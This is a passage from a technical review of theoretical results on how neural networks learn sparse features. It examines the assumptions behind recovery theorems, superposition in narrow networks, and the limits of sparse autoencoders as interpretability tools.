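The theorems on augmentation show that a network's output depends on a feature, which is a weaker result than neuron-level recovery. In Oh and Yun's proof, augmentation makes the network learn the features it would otherwise miss, but the network has only two neurons, one for each class, so each neuron responds to all the features of its class.

A feature that the network didn't learn is also hard to find in the network afterwards. If no neuron responds to v₂ more than faintly, a sparse autoencoder trained on the neurons' activations has almost nothing from which to reconstruct it. The lack of a latent for v₂ would then correctly reflect what the network learned, but the latents would not cover all the features in the data. Two networks can also learn different features that are all real, which is a separate issue from autoencoders disagreeing when they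 are trained on the same network.

A network can reach zero training error, like a low contrastive loss, without learning all the features. On the data of Chidambaram and colleagues, it can even reach perfect test accuracy without them, because one feature per class is enough to classify every new example. To detect that features are missing, one has to remove the feature that the network uses and see whether it can still classify the example, which requires knowing what the features are.

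## How restrictive the assumptions are

The adversarial, contrastive and multi-view theorems all concern networks with one hidden layer, trained on inputs built from orthogonal atoms. The papers describe some of these conditions as conveniences and others as part of the explanation. The table compares the assumptions and summarizes what each paper says about them. C is the number of classes in the multi-view model.

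| Assumption | Adversarial training (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Contrastive learning (Wen and Li) | Multi-view data (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Needed or a simplification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | D = d, orthogonal | D far below d, orthogonal, each atom spread over many coordinates | 2C atoms, far fewer than d, orthogonal | Orthogonality is a simplification in the adversarial and multi-view papers. The random mask needs spread-out atoms. |
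| Independence | Independent, symmetric coefficients | The same, with equal frequencies | Other classes' features occur at random; a class's own two usually occur together | No version with dependent coefficients for the first two |
| Sparsity | k below √d | k about log log D | At most a small power of C features from other classes | Necessary "in some sense" for the adversarial result; Wen and Li allow other frequencies |
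| Noise | Gaussian, possibly longer than the signal, plus small spikes along atoms | Gaussian, much longer than the signal | Gaussian, plus traces of all features | Flexible: robustness is also proved without noise, contrastive noise may be uneven, and the traces may follow any distribution |
| Width | d^(1+c) neurons | D^1.01 neurons | Between a power of log C and C neurons per class | The adversarial proof extends to wider networks. Two neurons per class could solve the multi-view task, but more make training easier. |
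| Initialisation | Small Gaussian weights; adversarial training starts from clean-trained weights | Very small Gaussian weights | Gaussian weights with variance 1/C | The clean-trained start is a convenience. The contrastive scale is "theoretically friendly", the multi-view one standard practice. |
| Biases | Raised by hand | Set and raised by hand | None; a smoothed ReLU suppresses weak inputs | Simplification |
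| Depth | One hidden layer | One hidden layer | One convolutional hidden layer | Open for the first two |
| Sample size | Polynomial in d | Fresh inputs at every step | C^1.2/μ examples | Other sizes work for multi-view data; unlimited data would not make clean training robust |

In both papers, Allen-Zhu and Li prove the orthogonal case and call the extension to incoherent atoms trivial. Incoherence is itself a substantial assumption. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a network can store different features along almost the same direction and still read each of them out linearly, so a successful linear readout is not evidence of incoherence. Nearly orthogonal directions are necessary only if the vectors that store the features and those that read them out all have lengths close to 1.

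### Sparse structure in images

Photographs have sparse descriptions, since Allen-Zhu and Li could reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from about 4 per cent of an adversarially trained AlexNet's first-layer features. But 4 per cent may be too dense for the theorem. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the number of active atoms, k, has to stay below about 55, ignoring constants. If the dictionary has as many atoms as the image has numbers, 4 per cent is about 120 active atoms. With a larger dictionary, the same percentage would exceed the limit by more.

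The evidence for multiple views is also incomplete. Allen-Zhu and Li split the channels of a trained ResNet among new networks, and also tried giving every new network the same averages of groups of channels. At a layer with 64 channels, single networks reached 69.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with eight channels each and 68.9 per cent with eight averages. Ensembles reached 78.2 per cent when their members used different channels, but only 72.9 per cent when all members used the same averages. Different channels therefore contain complementary information, which could come from separate views of an object, as the theory assumes, or from finer details of a single view.

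The model also leaves out the hierarchical structure of images. Edges make up wheels and wheels make up cars, so the atoms for a wheel's edges tend to appear together and are not independent. Wen and Li say that a hierarchical sparse-coding model would suit real images better and would probably require deeper networks.

### Rare features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so their frequencies are unknown, but word frequencies give an indirect indication. By Zipf's law, the thousandth most common word in a large text appears roughly a thousandth as often as the most common one, and the frequencies of features tied to particular words must be about as unequal.

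In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use synthetic features that are each active in between 0.05 and 40 per cent of inputs. These figures are design choices. They say they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy, because the true values for language models are unknown.

Unequal frequencies matter because, in the first phase of the supervised proof, an overlap grows in proportion to how often its atom occurs. The proof guarantees that a winning overlap grows about 20 times as fast as the threshold. If an atom is more than 20 times rarer than the others, its overlap could grow more slowly than the threshold even in the neuron best aligned with it, and no neuron would learn it. Raising the threshold more slowly would help the rare atom, but it would also let weaker overlaps with common atoms grow as fast as the threshold,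 so more neurons would learn mixtures of atoms.

### Features that occur together

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) looked for hierarchies in two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of 90 million texts. In the largest autoencoder for one of the models, they found 114,762 pairs of latents in which one behaved like a special case of the other. One chain led from music to jazz to John Coltrane. The pairs describe the autoencoder's latents, which may not match the model's own features, but such nesting is hard to reconcile with independent atoms.

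Dependence between atoms undermines the step of the proof in which each overlap grows separately. Once a neuron has become selective for atom 1, it learns almost only from inputs that contain atom 1. If the atoms are independent, its other overlaps therefore grow only about k/d times as fast as its overlap with atom 1. But if atom 2 occurs in half of the inputs that contain atom 1, the overlap with atom 2 grows about half as fast. The neuron then approaches M₁ + ½M₂, which has a cosine of 0.89 with M₁. If 20 atoms each co-occur with atom 1 this often, as might happen for a topic with its own vocabulary, the cosine falls to 0.41.

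In a hierarchy, the effect is larger for the more specific feature. Every input with a dog also contains an animal, so a neuron selective for dogs learns both atoms equally fast if their coefficients are equally large, and ends up with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. Dogs appear only occasionally in the inputs that activate a neuron selective for animals, so that neuron learns almost only the animal atom.

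Peng and colleagues found a similar mixture in their autoencoders, although these are trained to reconstruct rather than classify. With 512 latents, one latent responded to 88 to 100 per cent of inputs beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent still responded to every "ah" input but to only 24 to 39 per cent of the others. Those other prefixes now had their own latents, whose directions contained a sizeable component of the general "a" direction. The general latent recovered in the largest autoencoders. The smaller autoencoders did not lose it when they could use as many active latents per input (k) as the largest, so too strict a limit on k may have caused the problem.

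The largest autoencoders used k = 128 on embeddings of 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. This k was chosen rather than measured, but if the true value is close to it, the data are too dense for the supervised theorem, which limits k to about √d, or 55 to 64. After the first phase, the ratio of a neuron's winning component to the rest is √d/k. For d = 4,096, that would be about 0.5, so the cosine between the neuron's weight vector and its winning feature would be only 0.45.

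### Features that are active much of the time

Some latents are active too often to count as sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Their figures imply about 105 such latents near the model's output, so an average token activates more than ten of them.

Sun and colleagues tested whether training the autoencoder creates such latents. They removed from the model's activations the subspace that the dense latents span, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents did not have this effect. The results were the same for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The dense activity therefore comes from particular directions in the model's activations.

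Some of these directions have identifiable functions. They track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, influence how uncertain the model is about the next token, or promote tokens beginning with a particular letter. Gao and colleagues found earlier that the two densest latents in their autoencoders for the small language model GPT-2 always tracked position. One was more active later in the text and the other earlier, and they were active on about 40 and 35 per cent of tokens.

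Dense latents often come in pairs with opposite directions. Gao and colleagues suspected that training had failed and that the second latent only cancelled errors in the first. Sun and colleagues think that the pair represents both directions along one line, which a single latent can't do because its activations are never negative. Their removal experiment is evidence that the line is real in the model, but it doesn't establish this for every pair.

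Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. Even where the subspace is real, the individual latents may not match the model's own directions, because features that are nearly always active together don't determine a unique set of axes. The uniqueness theorems showed the same for atoms that always occur together.

Dense atoms would also disturb the training of other neurons. In the supervised proof's 10,000-dimensional example, an ordinary atom is active in 0.5 per cent of inputs. An otherwise similar atom active in 30 per cent would affect every neuron 60 times as often. At the start of training, about one neuron in 70 would overlap the dense atom enough for it to grow as fast as an ordinary atom does in a neuron it wins, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 for an ordinary atom. The dense atom would therefore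 enter many neurons that should each have learned only one other atom.

### Features that occupy curves and surfaces

A single atom can represent how strongly a property is present, but some properties have more structure than that. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a sphere in language models' activations on which positions correspond to those of stars and constellations in the night sky. It also describes a finding by Engels and colleagues that language models represent months and historical years along one-dimensional curves. Finally, it describes work by Gurnee and colleagues on a model that has to break lines at a fixed width. That model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve, and its attention heads twist the curve to compare the count with the line width.

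*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) compared several shapes for how models represent places on Earth and found that a sphere fitted best. For sentences giving a starting day and a duration, the representation formed a two-dimensional surface that reflected both. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how language models represent beliefs about a Gaussian distribution. Many local linear probes, each covering part of a curved surface, described these beliefs very well, but the curvature limited how far any single direction could be used.

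As an example of the effect on recovery, suppose the twelve months lie evenly around a circle. A dictionary could give each month its own atom and so a 1-sparse code, but neighbouring atoms would have a cosine of 0.87, far from incoherent. Two perpendicular atoms with positive and negative coefficients would also suffice, as would any rotation of the pair, but neither kind of dictionary contains a direction for "month" itself.

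For a quantity that varies continuously around a circle, 23 atoms are enough for every point to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its nearest atom. A sphere needs at least 200. Rotating all the atoms slightly gives an equally good dictionary. Two autoencoders may therefore each find many latents that respond to small regions, but place those regions differently, even though neither has missed an atom.

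### Theorems with weaker assumptions

Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary can recover common atoms even if it is too small to contain all the true ones. For a dictionary with m atoms, they add up the frequencies of all true atoms beyond the m most common. The dictionary recovers any atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times this sum. More unequal frequencies help here because they make the sum smaller.

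The guarantee is loose, however. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i² and the constants are 1, a dictionary of 10,000 atoms is guaranteed to recover only about 100. In simulations it recovered a much larger share. Peng and colleagues assume this power law for illustration and have not measured it in language models.

Their second theorem covers a simple hierarchy. The atoms form families of one parent and two children, and whenever the parent is active, so is exactly one child. For common families, the dictionary has latents that are active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. It does not necessarily recover their directions. If M₁ is the parent and M₂ the child,

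3M₁ + 2M₂ = 5M₁ + 2(M₂ − M₁),

and the two codes are active on the same inputs. The opposite change, adding the parent to the child's atom, fails when the child is stronger than the parent, because M₁ + 2M₂ = −M₁ + 2(M₁ + M₂) needs a negative coefficient. Peng and colleagues exclude negative coefficients and assume that such inputs occur.

Both theorems assume the correct k and apply to any dictionary whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. They don't establish whether gradient descent finds such a dictionary, and they don't cover the neurons of a classifier.

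Because Xing and colleagues study the best possible networks, they don't need to assume particular starting weights or a schedule for raising thresholds to prove their result on purification. But they consider only networks whose thresholds already filter out noise, and they still assume an orthogonal dictionary and independent coefficients.

The analyses of training dynamics relax one condition at a time. Ren and colleagues allow unequal strengths but drop the sparse code, while the analysis of contrastive learning on imbalanced data allows unequal frequencies and Transformer-based encoders. Wen and Li describe extending the analysis to deep networks trained on hierarchical sparse data as an important open direction.

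### When a simple model is enough

Allen-Zhu and Li call the sparse-coding model a "bridging tool" for comparing clean and adversarial training, and they say that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity.

This defence works when the aim is to show that a mechanism can produce an effect. If a network with unlimited data, orthogonal atoms and enough neurons still becomes vulnerable, then vulnerability does not require scarce data, overlapping atoms or too few neurons. The explanation is more convincing if removing the relevant structure also removes the effect. Allen-Zhu and Li say that for some data resembling a mixture of Gaussians, with labels from a linear classifier, clean training directly gives the most robust network possible. In the multi-view experiments, ensembles likewise gave almost no improvement on Gaussian inputs.

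Whether a simplification is harmless also depends on the conclusion. Assuming orthogonal atoms strengthens the result on the dense mixture but weakens the result on neuron-level recovery as evidence about real networks, because it removes one of the main obstacles to recovery. Claims that particular latents correspond to a model's own features depend even more on the data assumptions, and a theorem that starts from those assumptions cannot provide evidence that they hold.

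## From aligned neurons to sparse autoencoder features

The theorems on neuron-level recovery concern a network's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on its activations. Anyone who wants to use the theorems in support of SAE features has to connect the two in five steps:

1. The network's inputs are sparse combinations of atoms.
2. Training aligns the network with those atoms.
3. The activations are therefore sparse combinations of fixed directions, one per atom.
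4. The SAE with the lowest loss has those directions in its decoder.
5. Training the SAE finds this solution.

The two steps about the SAE need their own proofs. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) assume that activations are sparse combinations of fixed directions, and they show that an SAE can still bring an approximate form of its loss to zero without recovering any of those directions. That leaves open whether aligned neurons produce such activations, and whether the theorems cover the networks on which people use SAEs.

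### What aligned neurons imply for the activations

For Allen-Zhu and Li's network, the step from weights to activations takes a few lines. Suppose that every neuron that has won atom j has weights equal to Mⱼ, and ignore the dense mixture and the noise. With threshold b, each of these neurons outputs ReLU(zⱼ − b). Let gⱼ be a list with one entry per neuron, 1 for the neurons that won atom j and 0 for all others. Neurons that won nothing stay off, because their small overlaps never add up to the threshold. The activations of the whole layer are then

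h = ReLU(z₁ − b) g₁ + … + ReLU(z_D − b) g_D,

and the mirror-image neurons add a similar sum for negative coefficients.

This is the sparse-coding model again, with g₁, …, g_D as the atoms. At most about k of the terms are nonzero, and the directions are orthogonal as long as no neuron aligns with two atoms. So in this setting the activations have the form an SAE assumes.

But each direction is a small group of identical neurons, so one neuron from atom j's group is enough to tell whether atom j is active. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that every atom has at least one neuron that is sure to win it and at most d^0.01 that might, a bound that is meaningful only in the limit of large d. By the Gaussian count given earlier, a network wide enough to cover all 10,000 atoms would have about ten sure winners for each atom. An SAE could merge these ten copies into one latent, but so could grouping neurons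 by their correlations. An SAE could also separate the atoms of a neuron that has won two, but this is unnecessary because each atom has another neuron to itself.

The theorem allows the copies to differ in strength, in which case the directions are only approximately fixed. In the earlier worked example, the threshold is 0.042 and active coefficients can lie between 0.083 and 1. If one neuron has weights Mⱼ and its copy has ½Mⱼ, then at a coefficient of 0.083 the first outputs 0.042 and the second outputs 0. At a coefficient of 1, they output 0.96 and 0.46, so the direction has turned by about 26 degrees. An SAE might use two latents for this one atom.

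### More features than neurons

Researchers use SAEs because they think that language models have too few neurons for each feature to have its own. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features (k ≪ m ≪ D in the notation used here). The theorems on supervised, contrastive and multi-view training all concern networks with more neurons than atoms (m > D). They therefore apply only where one can read features directly from the neurons, without an SAE.

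The proof also does not extend easily to narrow networks. Suppose the supervised task has 10,000 atoms and the network has 1,000 neurons. If each neuron learned a different atom, the output would depend on only a tenth of the terms in ⟨u, z⟩ and would have the right sign only about 60 per cent of the time. To do better, some neurons would have to respond to more than one atom. The lottery at initialisation explains how a neuron comes to favour one atom, or occasionally two, but not how a layer could represent ten times as many atoms as it has neurons and keep them distinguishable.

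### What narrow networks learn

The evidence on narrow networks comes mostly from toy models, starting with a 2022 autoencoder in which Elhage and colleagues found that sparser features share dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, Scherlis and colleagues later calculated that in a quadratic version of this model, sharing dimensions can be optimal only if E[z⁴]/E[z²]² exceeds 3, its value for a Gaussian, where z is the feature's value. A feature that is always 0, 1 or −1, with both signs equally likely, meets this condition if it is active in fewer than a third of inputs.

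Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on D = 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with k = 50 active on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions of length about 1 and the rest had directions that had shrunk almost to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Above a critical width, every feature had a direction. This width scales as k log(D/k), which is about 265 here, with a constant factor of order one. Even the narrowest networks stored more features than they had dimensions. When the frequencies were unequal, the rarest features tended to be the ones without a direction.

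In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove upper and lower bounds on the loss for similar autoencoders, but a bound on the best possible loss doesn't determine what gradient descent finds.

These autoencoders also have an easier task than Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier. Each feature has its own input coordinate, and the loss compares every output with its feature, so the features are given in the training data. The experiments show how a network packs known features into too few dimensions, but not whether it would discover atoms hidden in dense inputs. Because the hidden layer is linear, its activations are sums of fixed directions by construction.

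Experiments with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons come closer to the theorems. In a toy model from 2025, a network with 50 neurons seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to the design, which accidentally mixed other inputs into each target. Without this mixing, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest.

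Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, got the same result with squared error. But when they raised the error to a higher power, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well, at every exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8. With the fourth power, each input switched on five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another input that used the same number of neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's.

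An SAE could be useful in this network because no single neuron identifies any of the directions the layer represents. A single positive input produces a nearly fixed pattern of activations, and two random patterns of this size have an average cosine of only about 0.11, so the layer holds 100 nearly orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions. The activations are not exactly sums of these patterns, however, because a negative input partly cancels a positive one before the ReLU at any neuron they share.

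Since the data and the width were the same in both cases, the loss alone determined whether the layer used superposition. Guo and colleagues found superposition with squared error, so the architecture must matter too. One possible reason is that their network has a ReLU after the decoder, which can remove small interference, whereas the 50-neuron network has a linear output. Language models use a different loss, cross-entropy, which none of these experiments tested.

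When inputs are not sparse, the features in a narrow network may hardly share neurons. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek and Bendjeddou, 2023) studies a small network that learns to imitate a larger one on Gaussian inputs. In the best of the solutions the paper analyses, every neuron but one copies a single neuron of the larger network, and the last averages all the others. For example, a network of 50 neurons imitating one of 100 would copy 49 neurons and average the other 51. In the paper's experiments, training ended either at this solution or at one in which each neuron roughly copied a different neuron of the larger network.

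This work makes superposition plausible, but none of it proves that a narrow network trained on labels finds the atoms of a sparse-coding model. It doesn't extend the theorems to the regime in which people use SAEs.

### Atoms of the data and variables of the network

Even if the activations contain the atoms of the data, the network may compute with something else. A discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* defines a feature as a linear direction in activation space with a specific function in the model, whereas an atom of the data is defined without reference to any model. The Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* similarly distinguishes features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

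One of the post's examples has four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so that two are active at a time, or it can give each combination its own latent, so that only one is. The second solution is sparser and has a lower L1 penalty. If colours and shapes have orthogonal directions of length one, the penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2 in the first solution and √2 ≈ 1.41 in the second. The SAE would then have a latent for blue squares, although no part of the network treats blue squares as a unit.

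Allen-Zhu and Li's network shows a different mismatch. All its output weights have the same size, so the output depends on the hidden layer only through one direction, the total activity of the neurons minus that of their mirror images. The network computes its estimate of ⟨u, z⟩ along this direction. An SAE wouldn't give this estimate a latent, because it is nonzero for nearly every input. It would instead return the atoms, which are inputs to the sum ⟨u, z⟩ but not the variable that determines the label.

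An SAE can also find structure that the network never uses. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so information can remain there even if no later layer uses it. For example, the neurons of a network trained on multi-view data may not respond to one feature of a class. If the network also passed its input along a residual stream, an SAE trained on that stream could still find a latent for that feature.

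Showing that a network uses a direction therefore requires evidence from outside the activations, such as the weights of later layers or the effect of an intervention. Being able to read a variable out is weak evidence that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random networks with one hidden layer make every pairwise AND of their sparse inputs readable without being trained to compute any.

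### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

An untrained network can pass on the sparse structure of its inputs as well. For any matrix W,

Wx = (WM)z + Wξ,

which is the same sparse code with a new dictionary, WM. The activations can therefore be sparse combinations of fixed directions even if training has not aligned anything.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what SAEs find in such networks. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream with k = 32 and 64 latents per dimension. They compared five versions of each model:

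- the trained model;
- the model at its original random initialisation;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector at every occurrence of a token.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, a language model wrote a description from examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in other examples were the ones that activated the latent.

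In the largest model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the untrained versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. The untrained versions were generally closer to the trained model than to the control on reconstruction measures.

The clearest difference was in how many different tokens activated a latent. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In the untrained versions, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

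The sparse-coding model may explain why the untrained versions did so well. Each token has a fixed embedding, so the vector that enters the first layer is a single atom from a dictionary of about 50,000. Random vectors in the largest model's 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so these vectors are close to ideal data for an SAE. A latent that responds to one token has recovered a real atom, but that atom comes from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. The control removes this dictionary because no vector occurs twice.

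Heap and colleagues leave open whether random layers only preserve sparse structure or also create it. When they passed synthetic data through a small random network, SAEs could represent the outputs almost as sparsely for Gaussian inputs as for sparse ones. This suggests that the layers create some of the sparse structure.

The experiment shows that a high average score is not evidence that training put the features there. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers, and the wider range of tokens in later layers suggests that they do. They also cite two earlier comparisons, on one-layer transformers and on models trained on chess games, in which SAEs did distinguish trained from random networks. (Randomising the directions of the SAE itself is a different control.)

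### Sparse weights without a sparsity penalty

The theorems better support the more modest claim that sparse structure in data can shape a network's weights even if nothing in the loss rewards sparsity. Allen-Zhu and Li's loss consists of only the classification error and weight decay, which penalizes every direction equally, yet neurons turn towards individual atoms. Wen and Li's contrastive loss has no sparsity penalty either.

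This answers the objection that SAE latents are sparse only because the SAE's training forces them to be. In at least some networks, the weights already have sparse structure before anyone trains an SAE. Allen-Zhu and Li also measured neuron activity in a wide ResNet and report that it became sparser during ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

However, part of the sparsity in the proof comes from thresholds that Allen-Zhu and Li raise by hand. Alignment also doesn't require sparse data, since Ren and colleagues prove it for Gaussian inputs. So the theorems make it more plausible that a trained language model has sparse features, but they don't show that any particular latent is one of them.

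Since the claim is about weights, one could test it by comparing how well weights align with SAE directions in trained and untrained transformers. In an untrained transformer, the weights that read from the residual stream are independent of the directions an SAE finds there, so they should align with those directions no more often than chance. If training has adapted the weights to these directions, they should align more strongly in the trained model. This test would separate features the network has learned to read from those it only inherits from the text, which the scores of Heap and colleagues could not do.

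## Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

Even when a network's activations are exactly sparse combinations of fixed directions, an SAE will recover those directions only if they minimise its loss and training reaches that minimum, and either condition can fail.

### What reconstruction error can determine

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a very simple SAE with no biases and no sparsity penalty:

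ẑ = ReLU(Wx), x̂ = Wᵀẑ.

Cui and colleagues study noiseless inputs x = Mz, where the columns of M are the atoms and each nonnegative coefficient in z is independently zero with probability S. They conclude that the weights W = Mᵀ minimise the reconstruction error when the atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The latents then point along the true atoms, but their activations can be wrong.

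Take two atoms in one dimension, 1 and −1. The code z = (1.0, 0.8) gives the input x = 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The first latent outputs 0.2 and the second outputs ReLU(−0.2) = 0, so the first feature has shrunk to a fifth of its true value and the second has vanished. The reconstruction is still perfect. For W = Mᵀ, the two kinds of error differ by

‖x − x̂‖² − ‖z − ẑ‖² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ(MᵀM − I)(z − ẑ),

which is −1.28 here, because the input has no error and each coefficient is off by 0.8.

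No other method could do better in this example, since the code (0.2, 0) produces the same input. The SAE makes an avoidable error when three atoms lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. For the code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the latents output (0.3, 0, 0). These three atoms sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every coefficient leaves the input unchanged, and (0.4, 0.2, 0) is an exact code with two active atoms. A better encoder would have kept the second feature, though it could not have recovered the third.

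Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes complete as the sparsity S approaches 1. Nearly every nonzero input then contains a single atom. If no two atoms have a positive inner product, the matching latent outputs the right coefficient and the others stay off. This sparsity is extreme, because with 10,000 atoms, if only 1 per cent of nonzero inputs may contain more than one atom, each atom can be active in only about two inputs per million, and 98 per cent of all inputs are zero.

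The condition on inner products is also restrictive, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy it. Cui and colleagues simulated 200 atoms in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. Each latent still responded to fewer atoms as the codes became sparser.

A further theorem says that in this limit the minimum is unique when m = D, but it needs an exception. Take any set of d perpendicular unit vectors and give the SAE one latent for each vector and one for its opposite. For each vector u, the two latents together contribute

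u ReLU(⟨u, x⟩) − u ReLU(−⟨u, x⟩) = u⟨u, x⟩,

so 2d latents rebuild every input exactly, whatever the atoms are. If the true atoms are the four directions along two axes, latents rotated by 45 degrees do just as well. In the 120-degree example, four such latents even have a lower error than the true atoms, although the theorem for denser codes allows extra latents.

Reconstruction error alone therefore can't identify the atoms. The rotated latents need two activations, totaling √2 instead of 1, to represent one atom, so a sparsity penalty would be higher for them. Tang and colleagues likewise found solutions with zero loss and no recovered atoms, which are possible because their loss has no sparsity penalty.

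Cui and colleagues instead propose weighting the coordinates of the reconstruction error, with less weight on coordinates where many atoms overlap, so that the loss follows the error in the code more closely. Nobody knows where the atoms of a real model overlap, so the method uses variance as a proxy for overlap. On the language model Pythia-160M, weighting raised automated interpretability scores by 3.8 points on average. Heap and colleagues found that untrained transformers can score well on such measures, so this improvement is weak evidence of better recovery. Weighting also cannot restore information that the input has lost, as in the one-dimensional example.

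### What the sparsity penalty prefers

A sparsity penalty rules out some false solutions but introduces biases of its own. Dorrell studies these biases without assuming that the data have a true dictionary. He uses the standard loss with an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder directions, but lets the codes take any nonnegative values instead of computing them with an encoder.

Every minimum of this loss has to satisfy a condition that links the directions of the latents to the inputs on which they are active. Let c be the cosine between the directions of latents 1 and 2. Then −c must lie within the range of

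ẑ₂ / (average of ẑ₂) − 1

over the inputs on which latent 1 is off. If latent 1 represents dogs and latent 2 labradors, latent 2 is off whenever latent 1 is. The expression is then always −1, so c must be 1 and the two directions must be identical. This is why, as noted earlier, an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a latent for all dogs and a separate one for labradors.

A sparse autoencoder can avoid the problem through feature absorption or feature splitting. In absorption, only the labrador latent responds to labradors, and the "dog" latent responds to all other dogs. In splitting, each breed has its own latent, and there is no general "dog" latent. Both make the latents mutually exclusive. If labradors appear in 1 per cent of inputs, always at the same strength, the expression after absorption ranges from −1 to 99, which permits any angle.

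A dictionary that has no labrador atom also distorts the dog direction. Suppose a quarter of dogs are labradors and both atoms have coefficient 1 when active. The direction that best reconstructs dogs is then M_dog + ¼M_labrador, which has a cosine of 0.97 with the true dog atom. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary must mix in the missing feature in this way, even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular.

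The same loss explains why dense latents come in opposite pairs. Dorrell solves the problem completely for data on a line. When the penalty is small, the total activity is the sum of the data points' distances from the bias, so the best bias is the median. If a quantity takes its lowest value in more than half of the inputs, the median is that value and one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimum has two latents pointing in opposite directions, each active at most half the time. This supports Sun and colleagues' view that such a pair can represent one real variable. But activity switches from one latent to the other at the median, which need not be a meaningful zero for the network.

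Beyond some width, making the SAE wider stops bringing the optimum closer to the true atoms. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing along their sum could reconstruct it equally well with less activity, as with the coloured shapes in the previous section. With unlimited latents, the optimum therefore has a separate latent for every direction from the bias in which data lie, except for inputs too close to the bias to be worth encoding. Even if the data were built from a true dictionary, the optimum for a wide enough SAE would have a separate latent for each proportion in which two atoms occur together. Finding finer features with a larger SAE is therefore not in itself evidence that the model has finer structure.

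### What a one-layer encoder cannot compute

A real SAE cannot choose its codes freely. It computes each latent's activation from one weighted sum of the input. Suppose that two atoms are active, so x = aM₁ + bM₂. A latent for the first atom receives

⟨w, x⟩ = a⟨w, M₁⟩ + b⟨w, M₂⟩,

and it should output a whatever the value of b. This requires ⟨w, M₂⟩ = 0, and the same for every other atom that can occur with M₁. As in Spielman and colleagues' method, a suitable w exists if the atoms are linearly independent, even when they overlap, but generally not if the dictionary is overcomplete.

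O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove more generally that when D > d and at least two atoms can be active, no encoder of this form computes every sparse code correctly. This holds even if the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property and a slower method could find the codes. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

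The gap can be small. In 4,096 dimensions, two random atoms typically have a cosine of magnitude 1/64. If 50 atoms are active with coefficients of magnitude 1 and the encoder's weights are the atoms themselves, interference changes each coefficient by about 0.11. O'Neill and colleagues note that their theorem is consistent with earlier recovery proofs for autoencoders, because those proofs cover particular distributions of codes rather than all sparse codes.

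In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) consider noisy data in which each atom is either on or off. They prove that if an atom overlaps even one other atom without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that the first atom is on.

Their example is a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. Rain also wets the roof, so a wet roof makes rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely. How much the roof should count depends on how wet the lawn is. A single weighted sum fixes the roof's weight relative to the lawn's, so it cannot give the right probability for every combination of the two.

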